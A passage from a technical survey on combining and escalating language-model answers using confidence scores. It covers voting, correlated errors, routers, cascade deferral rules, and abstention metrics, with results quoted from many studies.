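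Another remedy is to have one evaluator score every answer, so all the scores come from the same source. This needs no labels for calibration, but it adds a model call for each answer, and the evaluator may make the same mistakes as the models it scores. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used some models to judge others and found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company as the judge. When both make the same mistake, the judge marks it as right. A judge also underrates more accurate models, because it rejects their right answers to questions it gets wrong.

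*Who Should Lead Decoding Now?* has every model score every answer and averages the results, which reduces the influence of any single evaluator. Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2025) do this in *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems*, using the average log-probability per token as the score. With N models and one answer each, this takes N² scoring passes, or nine for three models and 100 for ten. Each pass is much faster than writing an answer because the model processes the whole text at once. But the method requires every model to provide probabilities for text that another model wrote.

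The selection method uses uncertainty scores only when there is no clear majority among the models' answers. On six subjects from MMLU, with three models of seven or eight billion parameters, its accuracy was 57.9%, compared with 54.5% when ties were broken at random. An oracle would have reached 72.2%. On GSM8K, three answers from each model gave 77.2%, while nine answers from the best model alone gave 82.6%, so the method didn't make up for including weaker models.

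### Grouping answers and adding their confidences

A third remedy groups answers that mean the same, adds the confidences in each group, and returns the answer with the highest total. Suppose three models name a city:

| Paris | Lyon | Lyon | Total for Paris | Total for Lyon | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 | Lyon |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Paris |

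In the first case, the system chooses the majority answer, even though the most confident model gave a different one. In the second, the models in the majority have too little confidence in their answer, so the system chooses the single confident answer instead.

How much weighting votes by confidence can help depends on how informative the confidences are. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives an idealized example with one right answer and one wrong answer. The right answer needs more than half the votes to win an unweighted vote, but only more than a third if each vote for it counts double.

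Adding confidences needs no labels, but the system must recognize which answers are equivalent, and a grouping error can split a majority. Adding also doesn't put the scores on a common scale, so a model whose confidence is always 0.9 has too much influence. With only two models, such as A and B, adding can't improve on picking the answer with the higher confidence, because when the models disagree, each answer is its own group.

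Even with calibrated scores, there is a better way to weight votes than adding up the scores. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if there are only two answers and mistakes are independent, the best weight for a vote is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance that the voter is right. In the first Paris example, this gives Paris 2.20 and Lyon 0 + 0.41, so Paris wins. The 0 comes from the model with a confidence of 0.5, which is only guessing between the two cities.

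Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many possible answers, because two wrong models are then unlikely to give the same city by chance. Suppose each model's mistakes are independent and spread evenly over k wrong cities. By Bayes' rule, Lyon is more likely than Paris if k is at least 7 in the first example and at least 32 in the second, whereas adding confidences gives the same result whatever k is.

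### When models make the same mistakes

Voting among models works best when right answers agree and wrong ones differ, but wrong answers often agree too. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company made the same mistakes more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

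If the two models that answered "Lyon" learned the same false fact, the second model's answer adds no evidence. The sum of 1.1 then counts the same mistake twice, and Paris would be the better choice.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the effect. If N models are each right with probability p, and the average correlation between their correctness is ρ, the variance of the share of models that are right is

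p(1 − p)/N × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The average of N models with pairwise correlation ρ has the same variance as the average of N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent models. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured a correlation of 0.38 among 15 models on MMLU-Pro. By the formula, those 15 models are equivalent to 2.4 independent ones, and adding more models at the same correlation could never raise this number above about 2.6.

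*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

Choosing models whose mistakes differ can reduce wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups chosen for diversity with groups of similar ability, using majority votes that could end without an answer. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more right answers on nine. The gains were mostly small, such as about 0.9 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions on MMLU-Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, the diverse groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also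 1.2 fewer right ones, because they left more questions unanswered.

### What to compare a selector with

A fair test of a selector needs five baselines:

- Random choice picks one of the answers with equal probability. A selector that does worse is using a score that points the wrong way.
- The best single model answers every question alone. The evaluator should identify it on separate labelled questions, since choosing it on the test set makes this baseline slightly too strong.
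- An unweighted vote returns the most common answer, so it shows whether the confidences add anything to agreement.
- A trained ranker learns from labelled examples which answer to choose. It shows how much an operator gives up by using a score that needs no training.
- The oracle is right whenever at least one model is right.

Chen points out that no method that returns one of the models' answers can beat the oracle, whose accuracy is the share of questions that at least one model gets right. On MMLU-Pro, all 15 models failed on six of 200 questions, so the oracle reached 97%, compared with 85% for the best single model.

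The share of this gap that a selector closes is

share closed = (selector − best single model) / (oracle − best single model)

A selector scores 0 if it only matches the best single model, 1 if it is perfect, and below 0 if it does worse than the best single model. The next table applies the formula to average scores from *LLMRouterBench* (2026), as reported in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026). The benchmark tests routers, such as RouterDC and Avengers, which choose a model before any model has answered.

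| Method | Average score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Random model | 48.8 | −81% |
| RouterDC | 61.3 | −28% |
| Best single model | 68.0 | 0% |
| Avengers, the best router | 71.9 | 17% |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen with hindsight | 73.1 | 22% |
| Oracle | 91.6 | 100% |

RouterDC beats random choice by 12.5 points, but using the best single model for every question would be better and simpler. Even the best router does slightly worse than a fixed choice of one model per dataset. In a smaller test, *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) found that using the best model for each type of task recovered 19 of the 31 questions in the gap between the best single model and the oracle. The best model per task is therefore a useful sixth baseline when a test mixes several kinds of question.

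Routers may do poorly because the question alone reveals little about which model will fail. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 routers, found that many reached a similar accuracy far below the oracle, and suggested adding confidence estimates from a first attempt at the question. Answer selection can already use such estimates because it takes place after the models have answered.

The oracle's accuracy can also be misleadingly high on multiple-choice tests. If 15 models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions, but no selector could identify which one. Chen found that when models had to write their answers to a set of graduate-level science questions instead of choosing from options, there were more questions that every model got wrong.

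### RACER

*RACER*, by Hao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), combines routing, abstention and voting. A router predicts how well each model will do on the question. RACER then asks only the models whose predicted scores pass a threshold and combines their answers by a plain or weighted vote.

The method adds a "null" model that represents the possibility that every real model will fail. Its score is 1 minus the highest score of any real model, so it is high when no real model scores well. If no real model passes the threshold, the system abstains.

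To set the threshold, the operator needs labelled questions that show which models answered correctly. A miss is a question where the chosen set contains no model that was right or, if all of them were wrong, doesn't contain the null model. RACER picks the strictest threshold for which

(number of misses + 1) / (number of labelled questions + 1) ≤ α

With 99 labelled questions and α = 0.1, this allows up to nine misses. The average chance of a miss on a new question from the same source is then at most α. Loosening the threshold can only add models to the set, so it can never create a miss. Standard conformal risk control therefore works here, though it doesn't for selective risk.

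The guarantee doesn't cover the final answer. A set may contain one correct model and three wrong ones that outvote it. It may also contain both the null model and some real ones. The system then answers even if all the real models are wrong, and this doesn't count as a miss under the guarantee.

Hao and colleagues tested RACER with seven open models on four benchmarks. When they weighted votes by P(True), they used one model to score all the answers so that the scores were comparable. Compared with asking all seven models, RACER made up to 58.6% fewer model calls and raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. Its best average accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 57.1% for the best single model.

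Much of that five-point gain may come from matching models to benchmarks. Picking the best model for each benchmark from the published results also gives an average of 62.1%, though this uses hindsight. RACER scored higher than that choice on GSM8K (77.9% against 75.1%) and slightly lower on the other three.

### The September 2026 audit

Some systems use confidence routing, in which several agents discuss a problem and the most confident one speaks next. Jiang and colleagues audited this practice. Their main test used three copies of gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 olympiad-style mathematics problems. Before each turn, every agent privately gave an answer and stated its confidence, and the system chose the agent that stated the highest confidence. The researchers then calculated how often other rules would have chosen a correct answer from the same candidates. They repeated the test with biology questions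 and with Google's Gemma 4 31B.

| Model and subject | AUROC | Random choice | Highest confidence | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, mathematics | 0.721 | 0.490 | 0.497 | 0.549 |
| gpt-oss, biology | 0.637 | 0.569 | 0.532 | 0.622 |
| Gemma, biology | 0.537 | 0.455 | 0.399 | 0.609 |
| Gemma, mathematics | 0.440 | 0.474 | 0.362 | 0.566 |

Choosing the answer with the highest confidence was barely better than choosing at random in the first setting and worse in the other three. These comparisons have no confidence intervals, so the biology result for gpt-oss may partly reflect chance. For gpt-oss on mathematics, a separate analysis gives the highest-confidence rule a 95% interval of 0.477 to 0.519, which includes the result for random choice.

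The AUROCs in the table pool answers to different problems, so they partly measure whether confidence is higher on easy problems than on hard ones. For gpt-oss on mathematics, Jiang and colleagues also compared right and wrong answers within each decision. The right answer had the higher confidence in only 57% of these comparisons, counting ties as half, and about a third were ties. In one case, the three agents answered 27, 24 and 30, all with a confidence of 78 out of 100, and the system chose the right answer, 27, only because the agent that gave it came first.

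Better prediction of correctness didn't solve the problem of choosing among answers. A trained ranker reached a pooled AUROC of 0.806 but chose a right answer only 49.9% of the time. Its most useful input was the discussion round number, which is the same for every agent in a given decision and so can't by itself distinguish between their answers. A majority vote scored 49.6%, and adding the confidences of matching answers scored 50.1%, the best of any rule except the oracle.

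There was also little to gain from choosing among answers on mathematics, because only 1,184 of 11,122 decisions included both a right and a wrong answer. The agents ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. They were all copies of one model, so the audit has no best-single-model baseline and doesn't test whether scores are comparable between different models.

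### Tests in which confidence helped

Several studies found that weighting votes by confidence works better than a plain majority vote. Most of them, like the audit, used several answers from one model. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) weighted each answer by how confidence changed during the model's reasoning, which beat majority voting by 5.4% on average across the models and datasets tested. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found, in a small test with GPT-4.1 nano, that weighting answers by the model's stated confidence from 0 to 10 beat majority voting.

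Other gains are much smaller. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared the rules on 16 answers to each TriviaQA question:

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest confidence | 77.75% |
| Majority vote | 78.59% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 79.05% |
| Oracle | 87.19% |

The weighted vote closed about 5% of the gap between the majority vote and the oracle, while picking the answer with the highest confidence did worse than ignoring confidence. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) suggests why the same kind of score can work better as a weight. If a rule picks only the highest-scoring answer, one wrong answer with an unusually high score is enough to cause an error, and such outliers become more likely as the number of answers grows. In a weighted vote, the other answers can still outweigh the outlier.

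*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports the largest negative result. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model, and none beat a plain majority vote after correction for multiple comparisons. Weighted and unweighted votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases, so weighting could hardly change the result. Althoubi also found that when a model reasons before answering, its wrong answers agree with each other more often, which makes a mistaken majority harder to overturn.

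Part of the disagreement probably comes from how well each score separates right from wrong answers to the same question. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), switching from a majority vote to a confidence-weighted one changed accuracy by +1.5, +0.4 or −0.8 percentage points, depending on the model's training. The drop came from a model that stated only a few distinct confidence values, so its weights carried almost no information.

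Smith and Ferrie's results are more favorable to picking a single answer. They took three answers from the reasoning version of Qwen3.5-9B and returned the one rated highest by the second version of P(True). This method got 84.1% on MathVista, compared with 80.9% to 81.7% for the three sets of answers on their own. Choosing among answers from different models could also beat the best of those models, but often only when the uncertainty score was chosen to suit the models, dataset and prompt. Smith and Ferrie therefore recommend starting with several answers from one strong model, since even a poor choice among them is an answer from a good model.

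## Deciding when to call a stronger model

In a two-model cascade, the cheaper model answers every question first. If its confidence is below the threshold, the system calls the stronger model and returns that model's answer, even if the first one was right. A router instead picks a model in advance, so only one answer is generated per question, but the choice is based on the question alone. A cascade can also use the first answer to decide, but every escalated question requires two answers. Moslem and Kelleher (2026) survey both designs in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* and note that many working systems combine them.

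In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used trained probes to route questions among five options: two seven-billion-parameter models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort. For each option, a probe estimated the chance of success from the model's hidden state after the question and before the first word of the answer. The router subtracted λ times the expected cost from this chance and picked the option with the highest result, so a larger λ favored cheaper options. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the router matched the best option's 92% accuracy at about 70% lower cost. It also matched the best option on AIME 2025 at 37% lower cost, but that test has only 30 problems.

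The probes worked less well when the model reasoned for longer. As gpt-oss-20b went from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A cascade can avoid this problem by scoring the answer after the model finishes reasoning.

### The optimal rule

Suppose the first model has a chance p₁ of answering a question correctly and the second has a chance p₂. Let c be the cost of calling the second model, measured in right answers. With c = 0.05, the operator would pay for 20 calls to gain one more right answer. Keeping the first answer is worth p₁ and escalating is worth p₂ − c, so the system should escalate when

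p₂ − p₁ > c

A system should escalate a question to the stronger model when p₂ − p₁ exceeds c, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the cheap and stronger models answer correctly, and c is the cost of calling the stronger model relative to the cost of a wrong answer. The cheap model's cost doesn't affect the decision because that model has already run. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that this rule minimizes the error rate plus c times the share of questions escalated. An operator with a fixed number of calls should use them on the questions where p₂ − p₁ is largest, which is the same rule with c set by the budget.

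The next table applies the rule to two questions, with c = 0.10.

| | p₁ | p₂ | p₂ − p₁ | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | Keep the first answer |
| Question 2 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 | Escalate |

With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the system does the opposite. It sends question 1 to the second model, which is worse on that question, and keeps the first model's answer to question 2, where the second model is much better.

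| Policy | Expected right answers | After paying for calls |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate neither | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Escalate question 1 (threshold 0.5) | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Escalate one of the two at random | 1.025 | 0.925 |
| Escalate both (threshold 0.7) | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| Escalate question 2 (optimal rule) | 1.25 | 1.15 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the system does worse than if it picked which question to escalate by tossing a coin. No threshold on the first model's confidence can escalate question 2 without also escalating question 1. The right choice also depends on p₂, which better calibration wouldn't provide, since the first model's confidences here already equal its true chances of being correct.

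### When low confidence is enough

The first model's confidence is enough to make the best possible escalation decisions if it ranks questions in the same order as p₁ − p₂. The simplest case is when the second model is equally likely to be right on every question. If p₂ is always 0.9 and c is 0.1, the system should escalate when p₁ is below 0.8. If the second model is always right, the system should escalate when the first model's chance of a mistake, 1 − p₁, is above c. Chow's rule has the same form, except that the system abstains instead of escalating.

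Escalating the least confident answers still helps most if the second model also gets worse on hard questions, as long as it gets worse more slowly than the first. For example, if p₂ = 0.5 + 0.5p₁, escalating gains 0.5 when p₁ is 0 but only 0.1 when p₁ is 0.8.

Jitkrittum and colleagues describe three situations in which the two orders can differ, and they tested each with image classifiers.

The first is a specialist second model. The researchers paired a general classifier with a larger one trained on every dog picture in the ImageNet collection but only 2% or 4% of the other pictures. Low confidence alone is a poor reason to escalate to this model, because the general model is also unsure about many pictures that aren't dogs. Adding the second model's confidence to the rule clearly raised accuracy, but it made little difference when the second model had trained on all the pictures. A question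 answering system would have the same problem if it sent every question it was unsure about, including those about football, to a medical model.

Noisy labels are another way to waste calls to the stronger model. The researchers gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 dataset. Neither model can beat chance on such images, so the first model's low confidence triggers a call to the second that gains nothing. In question answering, a wrong reference answer has a similar effect on measured accuracy, because the stronger model gets no credit for being right.

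Under distribution shift, the questions a system receives differ from those its models were trained on. In one experiment, a smaller and a larger image classifier were trained on 500 images of each common class and 50 of each rare class, then tested on equal numbers of images from each class. The larger model did better on the rare classes, so those images were worth sending to it, but the smaller model's confidence didn't reliably identify them.

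One remedy is to predict p₂ − p₁ directly. The operator runs both models on a set of labelled questions and trains a small network on the results. The network's target is 1 if only the second model is right, −1 if only the first is right and 0 otherwise. Its input is the first model's output, so using it doesn't require calling the second model. Such rules beat plain confidence in all three situations, but they can overfit. When the dog specialist had also trained on 8% of the other pictures, the difference between the models became harder to predict, and one rule did much better on its training data than on new images.

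### Measuring accuracy against cost

The usual way to evaluate a cascade is to vary the threshold and plot accuracy against the share of questions escalated. The curve runs from the first model's accuracy to the second's. Random escalation gives a straight line between the same endpoints, which serves as the baseline. If the models are right on 60% and 80% of questions, escalating a random 25% gives 65% accuracy. A cascade that reaches 66% at that rate is six points better than the first model, but only one of those points comes from using the confidence score to choose which questions to escalate.

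An operator pays for computation, however, and not for a share of questions. If the first answer costs c₁, the score costs s, a call to the second model costs c₂ and the system escalates a share e of questions, the average cost per question is

c₁ + s + e · c₂

The cascade is cheaper than always using the second model only if e, the fraction of questions it escalates, is below 1 − (c₁ + s)/c₂, where c₁ is the cost of a first answer, s the cost of the uncertainty score, and c₂ the cost of a call to the second model. Suppose c₂ is ten times c₁. Token probabilities add almost no cost, so a cascade that uses them saves money if it escalates fewer than 90% of questions. Measuring agreement among ten further samples, each as expensive as the first answer, costs as much as a call to the second model, so the cascade can't save money at any threshold. If c₂ is 30 times c₁, a cascade that uses ten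 samples saves money if it escalates fewer than 63% of questions.

Scores that take little compute can also work well. Moslem and Kelleher describe a comparison of eight scores for deciding when to pass questions from small models to larger ones. Trained probes and token probabilities did better than the confidence that models stated.

The reported saving from a cascade depends on whether the cost formula counts every model that runs. *UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) tested a cascade outside question answering, on named-entity recognition, which here meant picking out details such as the camera and lens from 75,000 photo searches. The large model took 3.02 times as long as the small one. Kotte reports that the cascade cost 31% less than using the large model alone, with an F1 of 0.91 compared with 0.932. But when a query is escalated, the formula counts only the large model, although the small one has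 already run. The published figures imply that the system escalated about 53% of queries. Counting both models for those queries reduces the saving to about 13%.

### Why a good AUROC may not help

The gain from using confidence instead of escalating at random depends on two AUROCs. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, proves that for two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, the gain averaged over all escalation rates is

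a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − ½)

AUROC₁, the usual metric, measures how well the first model's confidence score separates its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC₂ measures how well the same score predicts whether the second model will be right. A high AUROC₂ makes the cascade less effective, because if the score is low on questions that are hard for both models, the second model receives questions it will also get wrong.

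Suppose the first model is right on 60% of questions, the second is right on 80%, and AUROC₁ is 0.80. If the score doesn't predict whether the second model is right, AUROC₂ is 0.5 and the average gain is 0.24 × 0.30, or 7.2 percentage points. If AUROC₂ is 0.70, the gain falls to 4.0 points, even though the score is just as good at detecting the first model's mistakes.

Bouchard also tested this with simulated scores. All had an AUROC of 0.90 for the first model's answers, but they differed in how much they reflected difficulty shared with other models. On SimpleQA, the first step of the cascade gained 3.2 points over random escalation when the scores reflected only the first model's correctness. When they reflected shared difficulty as much as the simulation allowed, the cascade did 1.8 points worse than random escalation.

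### Escalating uncertain judgements

One of the clearest successes of 2026 involves a model that checks answers instead of writing them. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) tested Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that outputs a probability for each possible judgement. Given a multiple-choice question from Global-MMLU-Lite and one proposed answer, Jev judged whether the answer was right. The test used 311 questions in 23 languages, each presented once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

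The researchers set the threshold at the tenth percentile of confidence on separate development questions. This sent 9.6% of the test judgements to GPT-6.1, a stronger and more expensive model.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Jev alone | 89.57% |
| Random escalation | 90.22% |
| Escalation of low-confidence judgements | 92.73% |
| GPT-6.1 alone | 96.1% |

The cascade closed almost half of the accuracy gap between the two models while sending fewer than a tenth of the judgements to GPT-6.1. Escalating 100 judgements raised the number of correct ones by about 33, compared with about seven when they were chosen at random. At published prices, 1,000 judgements would cost about $0.10 with the cascade, $0.03 with Jev alone and $0.82 with GPT-6.1 alone.

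Escalating the same judgements to Qwen3.8-27B also raised accuracy slightly, to 89.90%, even though Qwen is right on only 82.9% overall. Escalating randomly chosen judgements to Qwen lowered accuracy to 88.90%. As the optimal rule predicts, a second model that is less accurate on average can still improve accuracy if it is called on the right items.

The gains were much smaller on other tasks. When the task was to choose the better of two responses, escalating to GPT-6.1 left accuracy at 74.64%, probably because GPT-6.1 was no better at this than Jev. On summary ratings, escalation added 0.66 points. Liu and colleagues recommend using Jev alone when money is short.

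### Results across tasks and languages

*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller and larger versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. All the models had one to four billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The confidence score was the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely options. The table gives the accuracy of the Qwen3 pair. In the last three columns, 50% of questions are escalated to the larger model. The oracle escalates the questions that gain most from the larger model.

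| Benchmark | Small model | Large model | Random | Confidence | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele (reading) | 48.7% | 74.5% | 61.6% | 66.3% | 79.4% |
| SIB-200 (topics) | 75.3% | 84.3% | 79.7% | 83.2% | 87.9% |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite (knowledge and reasoning) | 20.8% | 29.3% | 25.0% | 24.9% | 36.2% |

Escalating by confidence outperformed random escalation for all three model families, by 1.4 to 4.7 points on Belebele and 2.5 to 5.6 points on SIB-200. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, the difference ranged from −1.0 to 1.1 points, and only the gain for Llama was statistically significant.

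The researchers also measured how well low confidence identified the questions that only the larger model got right. The average AUROC was 0.705 on SIB-200, 0.612 on Belebele and 0.510, close to chance, on MMLU-ProX-Lite. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, the small models often gave wrong answers with high confidence, getting 63% to 86% wrong even among the fifth of questions where their confidence was highest. The oracle's results show that escalating some of these questions would have helped, so the problem was that the score didn't distinguish them from the rest. Since even the larger models got fewer than 30% of the questions right, the result may not carry over to stronger pairs of models.

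A single threshold also escalated questions in some languages more often than in others. For the Qwen3 pair on Belebele, the escalation rate was 30 percentage points higher in the most escalated language than in the least escalated. English questions were usually escalated less often, at an average rate of 44% when the overall rate was 50%. Giving each language the same quota removed the gap and changed overall accuracy significantly in only two of nine settings. It raised accuracy in English by 1.35 points on average and lowered it by 0.26 to 0.56 points in the other three languages.

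Measured savings shrank quickly as the escalation rate rose. With 25% of questions escalated, the cascade took 27.5% to 58.2% less time than the large model alone. With 50% escalated, it took 0.9% to 32.3% less time, and in one case it used slightly more energy than the large model alone. Hossen and colleagues note that escalating low-confidence inputs can mean escalating unusually long ones, which take more computation to process.

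### How many models to include

A cascade can have more than two steps. Bouchard examined whether extra steps help, using eight models, nine confidence scores and five benchmarks covering general knowledge, trivia, mathematics and programming. For each of 500 budgets, Bouchard searched for the best models and thresholds on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, repeating this with 50 random splits. The study left out agreement, and confidence stated in a separate reply, because both need extra model calls.

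Two-model cascades beat the best single model available for the same money by 2.1 to 8.2 points, averaged over budgets. This comparison is stricter than one against the most expensive model, because an operator with a medium budget could buy a mid-priced model instead. Allowing three, four or five models gave no further gain in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points.

Overfitting explains only part of this. A search with more models and thresholds to choose from can fit chance patterns in the labelled questions. But even when the study chose and tested cascades on the same questions, so that overfitting couldn't hurt, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget.

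Score quality also limited deeper cascades. The real scores had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80 for the first model's answers. When simulated scores had an AUROC of 0.90 and reflected only whether the current model was correct, adding a third model improved results by 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. These gains disappeared when the simulated scores reflected difficulty shared across models.

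The same study tested the remedy from Jitkrittum and colleagues on language models. It trained some scores to predict whether the current answer was right and others, using the same inputs, to predict how much the next model would improve on it. In ten comparisons of two-model cascades, the scores trained to predict improvement did up to 2.7 points better and never more than 0.03 points worse. On SimpleQA and MMLU, however, an untrained score based on token probabilities did best.

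### Limiting the loss of accuracy

An operator may want a guarantee that the cascade is almost as accurate as always calling the stronger model. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides one by limiting how often the system keeps a wrong answer that the stronger model would have got right. The loss of accuracy can't exceed the share of questions on which this happens.

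They used an upper confidence limit on the rate of these events, as in the guaranteed thresholds for abstention. From 102 thresholds, they picked the lowest one that kept this limit within the tolerance. The guarantee holds with 95% confidence for questions from the same source.

In the test, Qwen3-8B stated its confidence on 4,828 mathematics questions and escalated to Qwen3.7-Flash when its confidence fell below a threshold. Half the questions were used to choose the threshold and half to test it. The table covers two existing training methods, RLCR and DCPO, which reward a model for stating accurate confidence. It also shows the effect of CalibSFT, an extra training stage introduced in the paper that teaches the model to use the whole confidence range. Savings count only the stronger model's tokens.

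| Training | Escalated, 1% tolerance | Tokens saved | Escalated, 2% tolerance | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 65.0% | 10.1% | 45.9% | 23.3% |
| RLCR with CalibSFT | 60.3% | 17.9% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| DCPO | 82.9% | 5.6% | 82.9% | 5.6% |
| DCPO with CalibSFT | 77.4% | 12.2% | 33.3% | 43.5% |

Always calling Qwen3.7-Flash gave an accuracy of 82.58%. Every cascade in the test averaged between 82.42% and 83.33%, so the largest loss was 0.16 points, far below either tolerance. The method is cautious partly because it does not count cases where the system keeps a right answer that the stronger model would have got wrong.

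DCPO alone escalated the same share of questions at both tolerances, probably because the model gave most answers one of a few confidence values. About 59% of its answers on the mathematics benchmarks had the same confidence value, and a threshold can't separate answers with equal scores.

The share of tokens saved is also much smaller than the share of questions the small model answers. With RLCR and a 2% tolerance, the system kept 54% of the small model's answers but saved only 23% of the stronger model's tokens. The escalated questions must therefore have needed longer answers than the rest. The savings would be smaller still after accounting for the compute used to run Qwen3-8B on every question.

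## Comparing direct and extrinsic results in published studies

Soudani and colleagues tested the uncertainty score R2C (Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning Consistency) by AUROC, abstention and model selection, using the same systems and datasets each time. R2C came first on average in all three tests, but the order of the other scores changed between AUROC and abstention. On one abstention metric, a system that never answers would have beaten every score except R2C.

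### How R2C works

The systems in the study answer a question in steps. At each step the model writes a thought and a search query, and a search engine returns three documents. When the model decides it has found enough information, it writes an answer.

R2C first lets the system finish normally and keeps its answer. It then reruns the system ten times, each time with one disturbance chosen at random:

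- Query paraphrasing keeps the thought at a random step but rewords the query, so the search may return different documents.
- Critical rethinking adds a step that dismisses the information found so far as unhelpful or misleading, and searches for something else.
- Answer validation applies to the final answer. The model checks whether the documents support it and whether it fully answers the question, then writes another query to improve it.

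After the disturbance, the system continues as usual until it produces a new answer. The confidence is the share of the ten new answers that match the original.

Asked for the home ground of an Australian football club, the system wrongly answered "Thebarton Oval". Only one of the ten reruns gave the same answer, so the confidence was 0.1. In another case, the system correctly named Adrian Lyne as the director of a 1987 thriller, but only four reruns gave the same answer. Soudani and colleagues count this as a failure of the score. The low confidence was arguably fair, though, because the original run seems to have identified the wrong actor before finding the right director, and reworded searches for that actor led to a different film.

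The disturbances make the system search more widely. R2C retrieved about 25 different documents per score, compared with about 15 for self-consistency, which reruns the system from scratch, and 16 for reasoning consistency. R2C's AUROC with three reruns was about as high as that of the other two methods with ten. *Entropic Claim Resolution* (2026) points out that scores of this kind are computed after the system has answered and don't help it choose which evidence to look for next.

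### Five systems and three datasets

The five systems were SelfAsk, ReAct, Search-o1, ReSearch and Search-R1. All ran on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, or on versions of it with extra training in search. Each answered 500 questions from each of three datasets. PopQA questions mostly need one fact, while HotpotQA and Musique questions need several linked facts. Exact match was the label for all 15 combinations of system and dataset.

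Search-R1, the most accurate system, got 41.6% of PopQA questions right, and no system got more than 16.6% on Musique. These low accuracies affect how to interpret the abstention results.

### How the order changes between AUROC and abstention

The table gives averages over the 15 combinations as percentages, so an AUROC of 82.0 is 0.820 on the usual scale. Every score used the same threshold of 0.9. AUARC is the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, which needs no threshold. "Retained documents" is a variant of reasoning consistency that keeps everything the system retrieved and regenerates only the last step.

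| Score | AUROC | Abstain accuracy | Abstain F1 | AUARC | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2C | 81.99 | 80.25 | 85.82 | 47.15 | 24 | 33 |
| P(True) | 76.65 | 72.76 | 77.74 | 42.27 | 44 | 49 |
| Reasoning consistency | 76.52 | 75.44 | 80.79 | 43.83 | 33 | 45 |
| Self-consistency | 74.29 | 74.27 | 79.72 | 42.67 | 32 | 47 |
| Retained documents | 70.57 | 65.48 | 69.79 | 38.42 | 49 | 57 |
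| Always abstain | – | 72.0 | 83.2 | – | 0 | – |

The last two columns and the bottom row are not in the paper. They are calculations from its tables, and they assume that the abstention test used the same answers and labels as the table of system accuracies. If a is abstain accuracy, F is abstain F1 and e is the system's error rate, all as fractions, then the share of questions on which the system withheld a wrong answer is

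D = F(1 − a) / (2(1 − F))

The share of right answers given is a − D, the share of wrong answers given is e − D, and coverage is the sum of the two.

R2C has the best result in every column that ranks the scores. Soudani and colleagues compared it with reasoning consistency in each of the 15 combinations. R2C's abstain accuracy was significantly higher in eight of them, and its abstain F1 was significantly higher in 14. For accuracy, they used McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where one score led to a good decision and the other to a bad one.

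P(True) fell from second place by AUROC to fourth by abstain accuracy. Its AUROC lead over reasoning consistency was only 0.13 points, so the two were practically tied. Surprisingly, it fell behind self-consistency in abstain accuracy, even though its AUROC was more than two points higher. Its AUROC rank also depended on the model, dropping to fourth when the systems ran on Gemma2-9B.

### What the shared threshold explains

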